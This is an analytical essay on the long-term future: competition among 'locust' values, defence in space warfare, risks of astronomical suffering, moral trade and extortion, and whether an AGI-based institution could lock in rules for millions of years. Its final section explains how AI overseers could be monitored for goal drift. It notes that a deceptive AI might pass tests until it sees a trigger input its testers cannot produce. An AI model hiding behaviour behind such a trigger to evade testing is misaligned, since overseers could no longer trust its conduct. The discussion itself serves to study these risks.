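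The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then copy it. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, brought the idea into discussions of AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumed that for any strategy an AI with other aims could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence.

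In the comments, Wei Dai objected that influence might not be enough to get people what they really want, for example if timing matters. He also doubted that people could copy strategies too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano thought that agents who care more than others about the distant future might gain a one-time advantage that left the basic dynamics unchanged. Dai answered that a one-time advantage could still deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano had stated the assumption for the sake of argument, and in his replies he added that it could fail if people handed their resources to an AI that did not share their values because doing so seemed a good idea at the time.

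Carlsmith's own counterexample is an agent he calls a "locust", which values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, locusts might burn nearly all of it to arrive at the next one 1 per cent sooner. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip machine can copy this strategy, because both want to use the galaxy for something else. Locusts would have no reason to sign a treaty against waste, because they value the consumption itself. Likewise, locusts that enjoy building weapons would have no reason to agree to end an arms race.

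Even so, locusts might accept a treaty about territory. Suppose one of the two rivals is a locust that cares only about how many units it burns. If both race, the locust burns 50 and the ordinary settler keeps 25. The settler could instead offer the locust 60 units and settle the other 40 slowly, keeping 36. Each does better by its own standards. The deal would fail if the locust cared most about burning quickly, or if it expected to win the whole region. It would also need a border that the settler can defend, because a locust that has burned its 60 units would have strong reason to try to take the other 40.

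One questioner pointed out that a bad value system can have handicaps too, and Carlsmith conceded that his locust example is slightly unfair, because he can pick any possible value system, while real competition may never produce the one that beats us. But he also sees a steady pressure towards locust-like values, because agents who come to value power or growth for its own sake may outcompete those who value it as a means. Hanson describes in detail how this could happen at a frontier of colonization. After enough generations of selection, the colonists at the front primarily value whatever keeps them there, although nobody designed them that way. But if long-range ships mean that there are few generations, there may be too little selection to produce locusts.

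Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith thinks that about a hundred years of success for liberal societies is too small a sample to rule this out.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
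- Other agents may save resources by not caring whether their successors share their values.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Agents who think less before acting may move faster, even if they would regret the result on reflection.

The possibility that mistreating minds gives their owners a competitive advantage matters most for the argument about central constraint, because it links a race for resources to the mass suffering that the constraint is supposed to prevent. If there were such an advantage, a society that refused to mistreat minds could lose its share of space to societies that did. Copying them would not help. Carlsmith raises this as a worry but gives no evidence that the advantage exists.

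### How bad a world of locusts would be

Carlsmith is less sure than many writers that a world run by locusts would be worthless. He doubts that mindless replicators would win, because his locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems in competition with other clever agents, which would probably require high intelligence. He regrets that the word "locust" encourages the usual picture, in which competition eliminates consciousness, joy and everything else that does not contribute to power, until one optimal replicator fills the universe.

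A locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, which Carlsmith regards as an open question. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure would survive in the same way, and suspects that cooperation among the powerful would not extend to the weak. But competition might never settle on a single best form of life. He notes that competitive strength isn't a simple ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land, and there might be a changing ecosystem instead of endless copies of the same thing.

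Carlsmith compares such a future to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. The comparison will not reassure anyone who thinks that wild animals mostly suffer. Carlsmith thinks unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it. He concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, although he fears the top-down control this could involve.

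Another questioner suggested that competition might reward goodness, just as firms compete to satisfy customers. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the resources behind them. A market between a maker of staples and a maker of paperclips could run very efficiently with no conscious being in it.

### If territory is easy to defend

The main reply to Carlsmith is that locusts may be unable to take what others already hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant at perhaps 80 per cent, meaning roughly that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them against others. He concluded that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future in expectation, far less than he thought Carlsmith's conclusion implied.

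The figure of 20 per cent assumes that locusts take everything if attack is easier than defence and nothing if defence is easier. The second assumption is optimistic, because when defence is easier, it also protects whatever the locusts reach first. If they reached a tenth of the territory before anyone else, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28 per cent. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence is not dominant, and for as long as nobody knows whether it is.

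A reply in the same discussion relies, as Finnveden did, on the distances in space. Someone who holds a star system can use a small fraction of its resources for defence, while an attacker would have to send far more across interstellar distances. The reply also mentions a serious difficulty, which is that the most efficient large structures may be too cumbersome to dodge incoming fire, so defenders may have to give up a lot of efficiency to stay safe. Attackers might also be able to trigger a supernova or collapse large bodies into black holes. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent estimate treats vacuum decay separately, because it wouldn't gain anyone resources, and thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that someone in our universe could cause it.

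Beren Millidge, who says that he is not a physicist, reaches a similar conclusion in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that the conclusion may hold but that several steps in the argument for it do not. The review discusses defences including billions of small habitats on random orbits, which would leave an attacker no large target, and lasers that boil material off an approaching projectile to push it off course. It estimates that the lasers would have about 4,000 seconds to act on a projectile one light-hour away and moving at 0.9 times the speed of light.

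That time is much shorter if the defender must first see the projectile. Light takes 3,600 seconds to travel one light-hour, so a defender watching only from home would have 400 seconds left. Sensors posted far out would restore most of the warning time, because their signals travel faster than the projectile. Defenders may well have the advantage, but only if they have prepared over a large volume of space. An estimate of 80 per cent is one person's judgement about weapons that nobody has built.

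Even if the estimate is right, it does not make premise 2 false, because locusts would still burn whatever they held, violating any general limit on waste. But the damage would be roughly proportional to their territory, so a good future would no longer require the limit to hold everywhere. This result, which does not extend to captive minds, is consistent with Assadi, who lists a strong defensive advantage among the conditions for escaping competition.

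### Racing near the speed of light

Even when defence takes few resources, settlers still have a reason to race to arrive first. How much fuel they would burn to do so depends on how much speed the extra fuel adds.

The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* takes a pessimistic view. It starts from *Eternity in six hours*, a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a single solar system could send a probe to every reachable galaxy, at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light. Their probes are idle in flight. The post argues that probes which gathered material and copied themselves on the way would do better, because they could reach all parts of a galaxy at once, while a single idle probe would arrive at one place and need tens of thousands of years to spread.

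Gathering material at such speeds is extremely wasteful. Gas and stars are nearly stationary relative to the probe, so it has to accelerate whatever it keeps and throw other matter backwards. The faster it moves, the more stationary material it needs for the same amount of usable energy. Later travellers would find the matter it throws back harder to use. The author fears that settlers following their own incentives would burn a large share of the resources within reach, perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel. He does not know what would remain, and he is open to the view that losing so much computing capacity would matter less than the size of the loss suggests.

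A commenter objected that going from 0.99 to 0.999 times the speed of light takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little extra distance. Kinetic energy per kilogram rises about 3.5 times, while speed rises by only 0.9 per cent. By contrast, going from 0.1 to 0.2 times the speed of light takes about four times the energy but halves the journey time. The commenter added that a probe flying straight at 0.99 would beat one that flew at 0.999 but made detours to collect fuel. The author replied that probes could stop rarely enough to keep a high average speed, and that among probes taking similar routes, the pressure to go faster would continue as far as technology allowed.

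Both points can be right, because a tiny advantage in speed decides a race between equals but not a race in which someone has a head start. If two ships leave the same place at the same moment, the one at 0.999 reaches every star first. But it gains only 0.0091 years for each light-year travelled. A ship that left 1,000 years earlier at 0.99 would stay in front for about 110,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. With speeds of 0.2 and 0.1, the same head start would last only 200 light-years. (These figures ignore stops and the expansion of the universe.)

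Near the speed of light, therefore, settlers with a good head start have little reason to burn more, and a wasteful rival has little chance of taking everything from them. In the example with 100 units, the rival would get less than the 90 it needs to make racing worthwhile. Premise 2 is weaker in this case than Hanson's model suggests. It is stronger for slow ships, whose owners can gain a lot by burning more, but slow ships also leave more time for messages to pass between colonies. *Relativistic Colonization* predicts that coordination would be substantially easier at such speeds for that reason. One reader took the post as an argument for establishing a singleton before anyone develops powerful space technology. Its author replied that he disliked the concept and preferred to use the model to work out exactly what kind of coordination would prevent the waste.

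But if a head start matters so much, the competition shifts to the period before departure. Another comment on Carlsmith's talk warns of a race to launch probes early, which would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage and make it harder to get safeguards in place everywhere. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a weaker power on Earth could overtake today's leading power by starting first on a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's light. Limiting fuel would not slow such a race. The limit would have to be on departures, bind every power able to launch, and take effect before the first launch.

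## Mass suffering: must a prohibition hold everywhere?

If territory in space is easy to defend, a civilisation can tolerate a few wasteful settlers, because it loses little beyond the resources they use. Settlers who create suffering minds also use resources, but the suffering counts against the good that others do elsewhere, so even a few of these settlers might spoil the future.

### How suffering on a vast scale could arise

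*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering risks by cause. Suffering is incidental if it is a by-product of something else people want, agential if somebody intends it, and natural if no powerful agent is involved. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that they might cover only a small fraction of the real risks, because the others may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for scholars in the Middle Ages.

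Factory farming is his model for incidental suffering. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet demand. Similar incentives could one day cause suffering on a far larger scale. Evolution relies on pain, which suggests that learning may be more efficient with penalties as well as rewards, and sufficiently complex artificial learners might be able to suffer. Researchers might simulate huge numbers of minds to study them, and game designers might fill their games with characters who feel their injuries. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that a player of an ordinary computer game may kill thousands of opponents. If those opponents could suffer, a popular game would have far more victims than players.

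A single ruler could do this on an enormous scale. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that one star might support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. Incidental suffering could also spread through a whole economy. Bostrom imagined a world in which most minds are uploads (human minds copied onto computers) that work constantly. Happy uploads might not be the most productive, and if anxious or unhappy ones did better, every employer would have a reason to use them. Hanson expects the workers in such an economy to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on a lucky coincidence between what is profitable and what is pleasant.

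Outsiders would find this kind of suffering hard to detect. From a distance, a computer running suffering minds looks much like one forecasting the weather, since both use power and give off heat. An inspector on site would have to know which processes can suffer, and even the owner might not know that. The simpler those processes can be, the more likely someone indifferent to suffering is to create vast numbers of them by accident.

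A single person with enough power could cause agential suffering. Baumann lists sadism, hatred of another group and the desire for revenge among the motives. He hopes that sadists will be rare and that social pressure or the law will restrain them, but someone who rules a star system may face neither. Sadists also have reason to hide what they do. Outsiders are more likely to notice a society that punishes people as a warning, or someone who threatens to torture minds unless a rival gives way, because these offenders want others to know. In all these cases, outsiders would have to get past the offender's defences to intervene.

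Wild animals, the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, are subject to natural suffering from hunger, disease, injury and predation. Baumann worries less about such suffering arising independently on other planets, because astronomers have found no sign of alien life. If people spread wild animals by terraforming (altering a planet until Earth life can live there), he would class the resulting suffering as incidental. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* lists the spread of wild animals first among the ways colonisation could multiply suffering even with humans in control. A single settler could introduce the animals, which could go on breeding after the settler had gone. Neighbours might well notice, because life changes a planet's atmosphere, but to stop the suffering they would have to destroy or redesign an ecosystem that many people would regard as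 precious.

### How much suffering a good future could contain

An illustrative calculation shows when suffering in a few places would outweigh everything else. Suppose that a share *f* of civilisation's resources produces suffering, the rest produces good lives, and each unit spent on suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit spent on good lives. The total value of the future is then

(1 − *f*) − *kf*,

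which is negative when *f* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). A future with no suffering has a value of 1.

| *k* | Share of resources above which the total is negative | Offending systems needed, out of 1,000 | Total value if only one offends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 501 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 9% | 91 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | −0.001 |

Unless *k* is very large, a future with one terrible system in a thousand is still good on balance. But turning that system into a good one would add more value than founding another good one. When *k* is 10, it would add as much value as founding eleven.

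The value of *k* depends partly on ethics and partly on how many minds each side creates. If a miserable life is exactly as bad as a happy life is good, *k* is 1 only when the same resources support equal numbers of both. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. Suppose each of 999 systems has that many inhabitants, about 10<sup>14</sup> in total, and the last system runs 10<sup>25</sup> miserable minds on computers. The victims then outnumber the happy people by about a hundred billion to one, so that one system outweighs all the others even if suffering is given no extra moral weight.

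The good systems could offset the suffering by running happy minds on computers too. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman about civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce, even a weak bias towards benevolence could lead to more happiness than suffering. But nobody knows whether they do, and people who are content with ordinary lives may not want to fill their star systems with blissful machines.

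The share *f* can also grow. Suppose one system in a thousand uses suffering workers, and this makes its resources grow 1 per cent faster per century than everyone else's. If *k* is 10, the total turns negative after about 46,000 years. Secure borders could prevent this by keeping each system's share fixed. However, Carlsmith's talk on competition raises the possibility that mistreating minds brings such an advantage only as a worry, without evidence for it.

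### What different moral views imply

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, giving equal weight to both. According to Sotala and Gloor, they might accept astronomical numbers of suffering beings if that were the only way to get even more happiness. They would reject under all circumstances a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, counting everybody who will ever live. If *k* is 1 and offenders hold 1 per cent of resources, a universal ban would raise the value of the future by only two percentage points, so classical utilitarians would not sacrifice very much to make it universal.

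Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, which raises *k*. It could rise a lot, because future technology may create states worse than any that present brains can experience. But as long as *k* is finite, a good future can contain some suffering.

Some people believe that making existing people happy is important and creating miserable people is bad, but that creating happy people is not important. On a strict version of this view, filling 999 systems with happy newcomers adds nothing, so the first term of the formula becomes zero and even a tiny *f* makes the total negative. The same is true if happiness is valuable only because it prevents suffering, as some Epicureans and Buddhists have thought.

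Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a joyful city depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider colonising space, because almost any future we can expect would be much worse than Omelas. People who give suffering this absolute priority have reason to want the broadest possible ban. But history already contains torture, so in their view no ban could make the total positive, and the most anyone can do is minimise the number of victims. Even for them, the harm is proportional to that number, so 999 compliant systems are far better than 900.

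Defenders of rights do not need *f* or *k*, because the happiness of strangers does not satisfy a victim's claim to rescue. Sotala and Gloor mention rights to good treatment and meaningful autonomy, and a mind trapped in agony is denied both. But a right can apply everywhere even if some people violate it. Laws against murder cover a whole country although murders still happen, and nobody concludes that the country is worthless. Defenders of rights cannot accept a territory whose victims have nobody to appeal to. They would want a rule that exempts no one and a real prospect of rescue, which is less than a guarantee that no violation ever occurs. Rights also restrict the rescuers, who may not be entitled to kill innocent inhabitants to free the captives.

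The size of civilisation may matter as well. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), consider views that tally good and bad separately and limit how good the future can be, with no comparable limit on how bad. Suppose the good can never exceed 100 points, each offending system subtracts one, and one system in a thousand offends. A civilisation of 1,000 systems with 90 points of good has one offender, so its total is 89. A civilisation of a million systems has 1,000 offenders and at most 100 points of good, so its total is −900 or worse, although *f* is the same in both. On such views, a rate of violation that is tolerable at one size becomes intolerable as civilisation expands.

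Someone unsure which view is right might average *k* across the views, weighted by their confidence in each. With 90 per cent confidence that *k* is 1 and 10 per cent that it is 1,000, the average is about 101, and the total turns negative once offenders hold about 1 per cent of resources. This assumes that the moral views measure value on a common scale, which is disputable.

### Whether anyone would want it

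So far *f* has been an assumption, and it might be close to zero if hardly anyone wants others to suffer. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People tolerate factory farming because it is efficient, and for the same reason they could abandon it if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. But West admits that the desire for efficiency could also lead to game worlds full of suffering characters.

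Wealth should help, because people millions of times richer than we are could easily afford painless alternatives. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about relying on generosity. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion. Some people may also have selfish wants that never run out, such as collecting galaxies. The figures on giving are only weak evidence, since refusing to torture anyone usually costs less than philanthropy. Still, competition could keep even rich societies from choosing the kinder method if it is slower.

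Rarity is less reassuring when there are many territories. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, tell it to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy to rule with no restrictions. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty somewhere. If one person in a million wanted to use their territory for cruelty, about 8,000 territories would be used that way. A classical utilitarian could point out that *f* is only one in a million, but someone who thinks each victim has a claim to rescue would see 8,000 planets or galaxies full of people to save.

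Sotala and Gloor also suggest that suffering could accumulate without anyone choosing it. Competition may push civilisation in more or less random directions, many things have to go right for people to live well, and psychological research indicates that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. This argument is suggestive at best. The psychological research concerns human minds, and designers could give artificial minds quite different emotional responses. Even among humans, a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta found them more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, though Sotala and Gloor note that people who report satisfaction may still be suffering.

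### Whether reflection would lead people to reject it

A more hopeful possibility is that people with enough time and good advice would all come to oppose mass suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most powerful people will converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement about health and wealth may therefore be little evidence of future agreement, particularly since health and wealth are useful to people with almost any values.

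But their doubts concern a much narrower target, a future close to the best possible. People who will never agree on the ideal form of pleasure can still agree that a mind in agony should be relieved. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect people with different views to agree on the most urgent improvements before they reach the questions that divide them. Pain also gives those who feel it a direct reason to want it to stop, which might help very different minds recognise it as bad.

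But a being can dislike its own pain without caring about anyone else's. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and still eat meat. Much past moral progress came from oppressed groups who protested and went on strike, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can do neither. Designers might even create digital servants that never complain. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was slaughtering over 70 billion land animals.

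People can also avoid or ignore the conclusions of reflection. If believing that something is wrong automatically motivates people to stop doing it, those who benefit from suffering have a reason not to find out whether it is wrong. Otherwise, they can find out and carry on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to choose advisers who share their outlook, much as politicians do now. A dictator could do the same, with nobody to object.

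Convergence would also have to be almost complete. If people controlling 99 per cent of resources came to reject suffering and the rest devoted theirs to producing it, *f* would be 1 per cent, which is just enough to make the total negative when *k* is 100. Reflection may well greatly reduce the number of offenders, but there is little reason to expect every ruler of every system to come to reject suffering.

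### Paying others to stop

Those who care most about suffering might pay others not to cause it. Ord calls this kind of exchange moral trade. For example, someone might pay the owner of a caged bird to set it free. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a minority who cared about digital minds could greatly improve those minds' welfare this way if most people were indifferent and the improvements were cheap.

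Suppose a ruler gains 5 units of resources by using workers who suffer instead of painless machines, and a neighbour would give up to 50 units to end the practice. If the neighbour pays the ruler 10 units to stop, both are better off. The trade doesn't require force or a change in the ruler's values. This works best against incidental suffering, because the ruler doesn't value the suffering itself. A sadist would ask for more, and someone who valued cruelty above everything else would refuse any offer.

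The neighbour also has to know that the ruler has stopped. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, when they could exchange claims to resources that nobody has yet reached. They suggest that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. An iron-clad promise about minds in a distant star system would presumably require something there that could detect and stop a breach. Moral trade therefore still needs enforcement, though it changes who consents to it.

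A willingness to pay can also attract extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether Bob pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both sides prefer the deal to having no contact. But a buyer may be unable to tell trade from extortion, since a ruler who already uses suffering workers and one who created them in order to sell their release could make the same offer. Paying both rulers encourages more people to create victims. If the buyer refuses to pay, some extortionists may carry out their threats to show that they are serious.

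Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, gives figures that match the calculation above. If carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources and good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls by two percentage points. If the bad counts a hundred times as much as the good, the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, those who care about suffering could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, particularly if they are unwilling to make threats themselves.

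Laws against blackmail are not an easy solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be very difficult to draw an objective line between threats and ordinary bargaining. They are also unsure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. They have not studied the problem closely, and public research is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. Threats are a separate reason for wanting a common rule, since independent powers that trade freely might create suffering that none of them would have caused alone.

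### Superintelligence as cause and remedy

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton. With the right values, it could stop cruel rulers and economies that depend on suffering. In 2017, they thought superintelligence was the most likely route to a singleton, because neither a world government nor a worldwide convergence of values seemed likely soon.

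They also describe how such a machine could cause suffering. It might build workers that feel pain because pain makes them easier to control. It might run conscious simulations of people to study their psychology and then destroy them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Humans evolved empathy while living among others whose cooperation they needed, and a machine without equals might have no such reason to care about anyone.

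Good intentions would not be enough to prevent mass suffering. Bostrom estimated that 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. A classical utilitarian machine that took this literally would count a year's delay as a loss of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> lives, so it might send colonisation robots that suffer if painless ones took a year longer to design. A machine that learned its values from human history could also learn the wrong ones. Sotala and Gloor recall that some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain.

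One of their proposals is to build a machine that merely avoids creating vast suffering, which should be easier than building one that gets every human value right. Designers could give an AI a simple fallback goal to use if its main goal failed a safety check. But if the fallback goal were reducing suffering, rival machines could extort the AI by creating victims. Yudkowsky suggested never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that an accidental change of sign couldn't turn it into a description of the worst possible world.

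These arguments make it plausible that one powerful agency could prevent mass suffering throughout civilisation. Whether it would do so depends on its values, and a badly designed agency could cause more suffering than the many small rulers it replaced.

### Not settling space at all

If no authority can be trusted to police distant settlements, another way to avoid offenders is not to create any such settlements. Torres argued for this in 2018, predicting that settlers would diverge into civilisations and species with conflicting interests, powerful weapons and slow communications. Torres thought neither a common ruler nor mutual deterrence could reliably keep the peace among them. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion that every second of delay is "immensely desirable", and that a longer delay is better. The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a related case against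 large-scale settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020).

This argument is mainly about war. In the magazine essay *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concluded that colonisation could raise the probability of human annihilation, which is not the same as mass suffering. In Baumann's view, the two are connected because war encourages sadism, group hatred and revenge, and may lead people to threaten the worst outcomes they can produce. But Torres's reasoning hardly applies to a peaceful system whose economy depends on suffering workers.

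*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* warns of the opposite danger, that people will take sceptics like Torres too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Both sides can accept the claim in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humans lies in scenarios where they colonise space. Not colonising space would give up the 999 good systems along with the bad one. Whether that exchange is sensible again depends on *k*, and it is a terrible one for a classical utilitarian who expects *f* to be small.

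Staying at home does not avoid the need for a prohibition either, because one group that leaves can start the settlement that everyone else has agreed to forgo. A ban on departures would be easier to police, since everyone able to leave would still be in the same solar system, but it would have to last as long as anyone could leave.

### How far the first two premises hold

The premise that a universal and lasting prohibition is necessary is true by definition if the goal is a future with no mass suffering at all. It need not hold for a future that is merely good on balance, which can include some offenders if they hold few resources and *k* is modest. The premise that unconstrained actors would violate the prohibition is probably true in the sense that at least one of very many independent rulers would. There is much less reason to believe that offenders would control a large part of civilisation.

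People who give suffering absolute priority, or who think every victim has a claim to rescue, have a reason for a universal rule if even one offender is likely. Classical utilitarians would have such a reason only if they also expected offenders to gain a large share of resources, create far more minds than everyone else, or profit from threats. Each of these is possible but unproven.

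## Could a rule be kept in force for millions of years?

A lasting ban on mass suffering would have to survive far longer than any regime in history. The third premise of the case for central constraint is that someone could keep such a rule in force for as long as it is needed. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument for this premise, starting with why earlier attempts at permanence failed.

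### Why past regimes did not last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. The most relevant case here is Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. Its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, so the prohibition failed once a power beyond Japan's reach had the weapon.

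Rulers also grow old and die. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader brought some variation despite efforts to keep the regime unchanged. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Curing ageing would therefore do little by itself to keep a regime unchanged, since coups and wars would still replace leaders.

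New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Regimes also fall to revolts, either because soldiers and police change sides or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all these causes could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and an AI would not age. At technological maturity, when every major technology exists, no new invention could upset society. Even before then, a dominant coalition would probably be so far ahead that no invention would let a weak rival overtake it. AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals would not mutiny.

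Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds two more causes of change: governments have never been able to monitor everything that happens in their territory, and most elected governments want to improve society rather than keep it as it is. Technology could give governments far more control and leave less room for improvement.

All this makes history weak evidence that permanence is impossible, but it doesn't show that permanence is possible. The argument that it is possible comes largely from one line of work. In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) had already claimed that a stable, goal-directed artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make its own goals permanent. Parts of the joint paper began as an unfinished report of his, and Karnofsky relied on his informal notes. Formation Research accepts the joint paper's claims about digital storage and remarks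 that nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

### Storing values without loss

*AGI and Lock-in* defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It could be used to record values in more detail than writing allows. Nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. Future founders could leave behind digital copies of their minds, or an AI that had discussed a wide range of difficult cases with them.

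Such a record would have to survive random damage. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. A reply in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* estimates what this would take for a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes) over a billion years. It assumes that the machine resets the copies daily and that each bit flips with probability *p* of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per day, a rate taken from ordinary computer memory.

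| Copies of each bit | What causes an error | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One flip | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Two flips in a group on the same day | A million or two errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | Three flips in a group on the same day | 99.99% chance of no error anywhere |

With three copies, the chance of an error in a group is about 3*p*<sup>2</sup> per day, and with five it is about 10*p*<sup>3</sup>. Each additional pair of copies makes errors about 20 billion times rarer. With seven copies, the chance of any error in the petabyte over a trillion years is about one in 200 billion.

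These figures assume that bits fail independently, but an earthquake or a meteor could destroy many at once. The reply therefore adds backups at other sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces a lost copy within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site is working at every moment for a billion years. Five copies at each of five sites take 25 times the original storage. More efficient codes exist, but every such scheme needs a civilisation that can supply power and replace worn-out machines.

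Another participant asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for redundancy would lose to less careful rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would need this much protection. The rivals would also have reason to prevent random errors, which might split them into factions that a united enemy could conquer.

An institution also has to compute, and a mistake in one step can make all the later ones wrong. To prevent this, it can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. If *r* machines run each step, the chance that the most common answer is wrong falls roughly as e<sup>−*cr*</sup> for some constant *c*. A computation of *w* steps then has about *w*e<sup>−*cr*</sup> errors. To keep that number fixed as *w* grows, *r* only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as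 *w* log *w* instead of *w*. If each extra machine made an error ten times less likely, a computation a thousand times longer would need three more machines per step. Machines can also make mistakes when counting the answers, but they can be arranged so that such a mistake rarely affects many of them.

### Keeping an institution faithful to its goal

Error correction cannot prevent changes that come from learning. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers might be able to leave most of these influences out of an AI, but it would still have to learn about the world to act in it. If its goals were stored in a separate file, preserving that file would be enough. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AI, an ordinary experience might occasionally alter its goals. An AI's goals also depend on concepts,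 whose meaning can change as its understanding of the world changes.

Nobody can rule out that individual AIs will sometimes drift, so *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could stay faithful to its rules despite this. Suppose the institution has to decide whether a new machine breaks an old ban on weapons. It can start up an original copy of its AI judge, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It can also start many copies, show each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the case. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. Something may also be wrong if a less informed copy hears a fair summary of the verdict and is sure that the verdict breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.

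For routine work, the institution can often reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. Some jobs, such as research, require a long memory. For these, copies that have spent much less time on the subject can supervise the AI researcher and approve each new design. Supervisors might also check an AI's internal computations for signs of changed goals.

Majority voting can remove most random drift. If each of three judges has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five judges, the figure is about 1 in 100,000. But voting doesn't help against an argument that misleads every judge in the same way. To guard against such arguments, an institution could build simple AIs to recognise and avoid them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. Given these options, the authors think it more likely than not that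 an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

Tests can fail too, because a deceptive AI could behave well until it received an input that its testers cannot generate but it can recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would then have to rely on supervising the AI or reading its computations.

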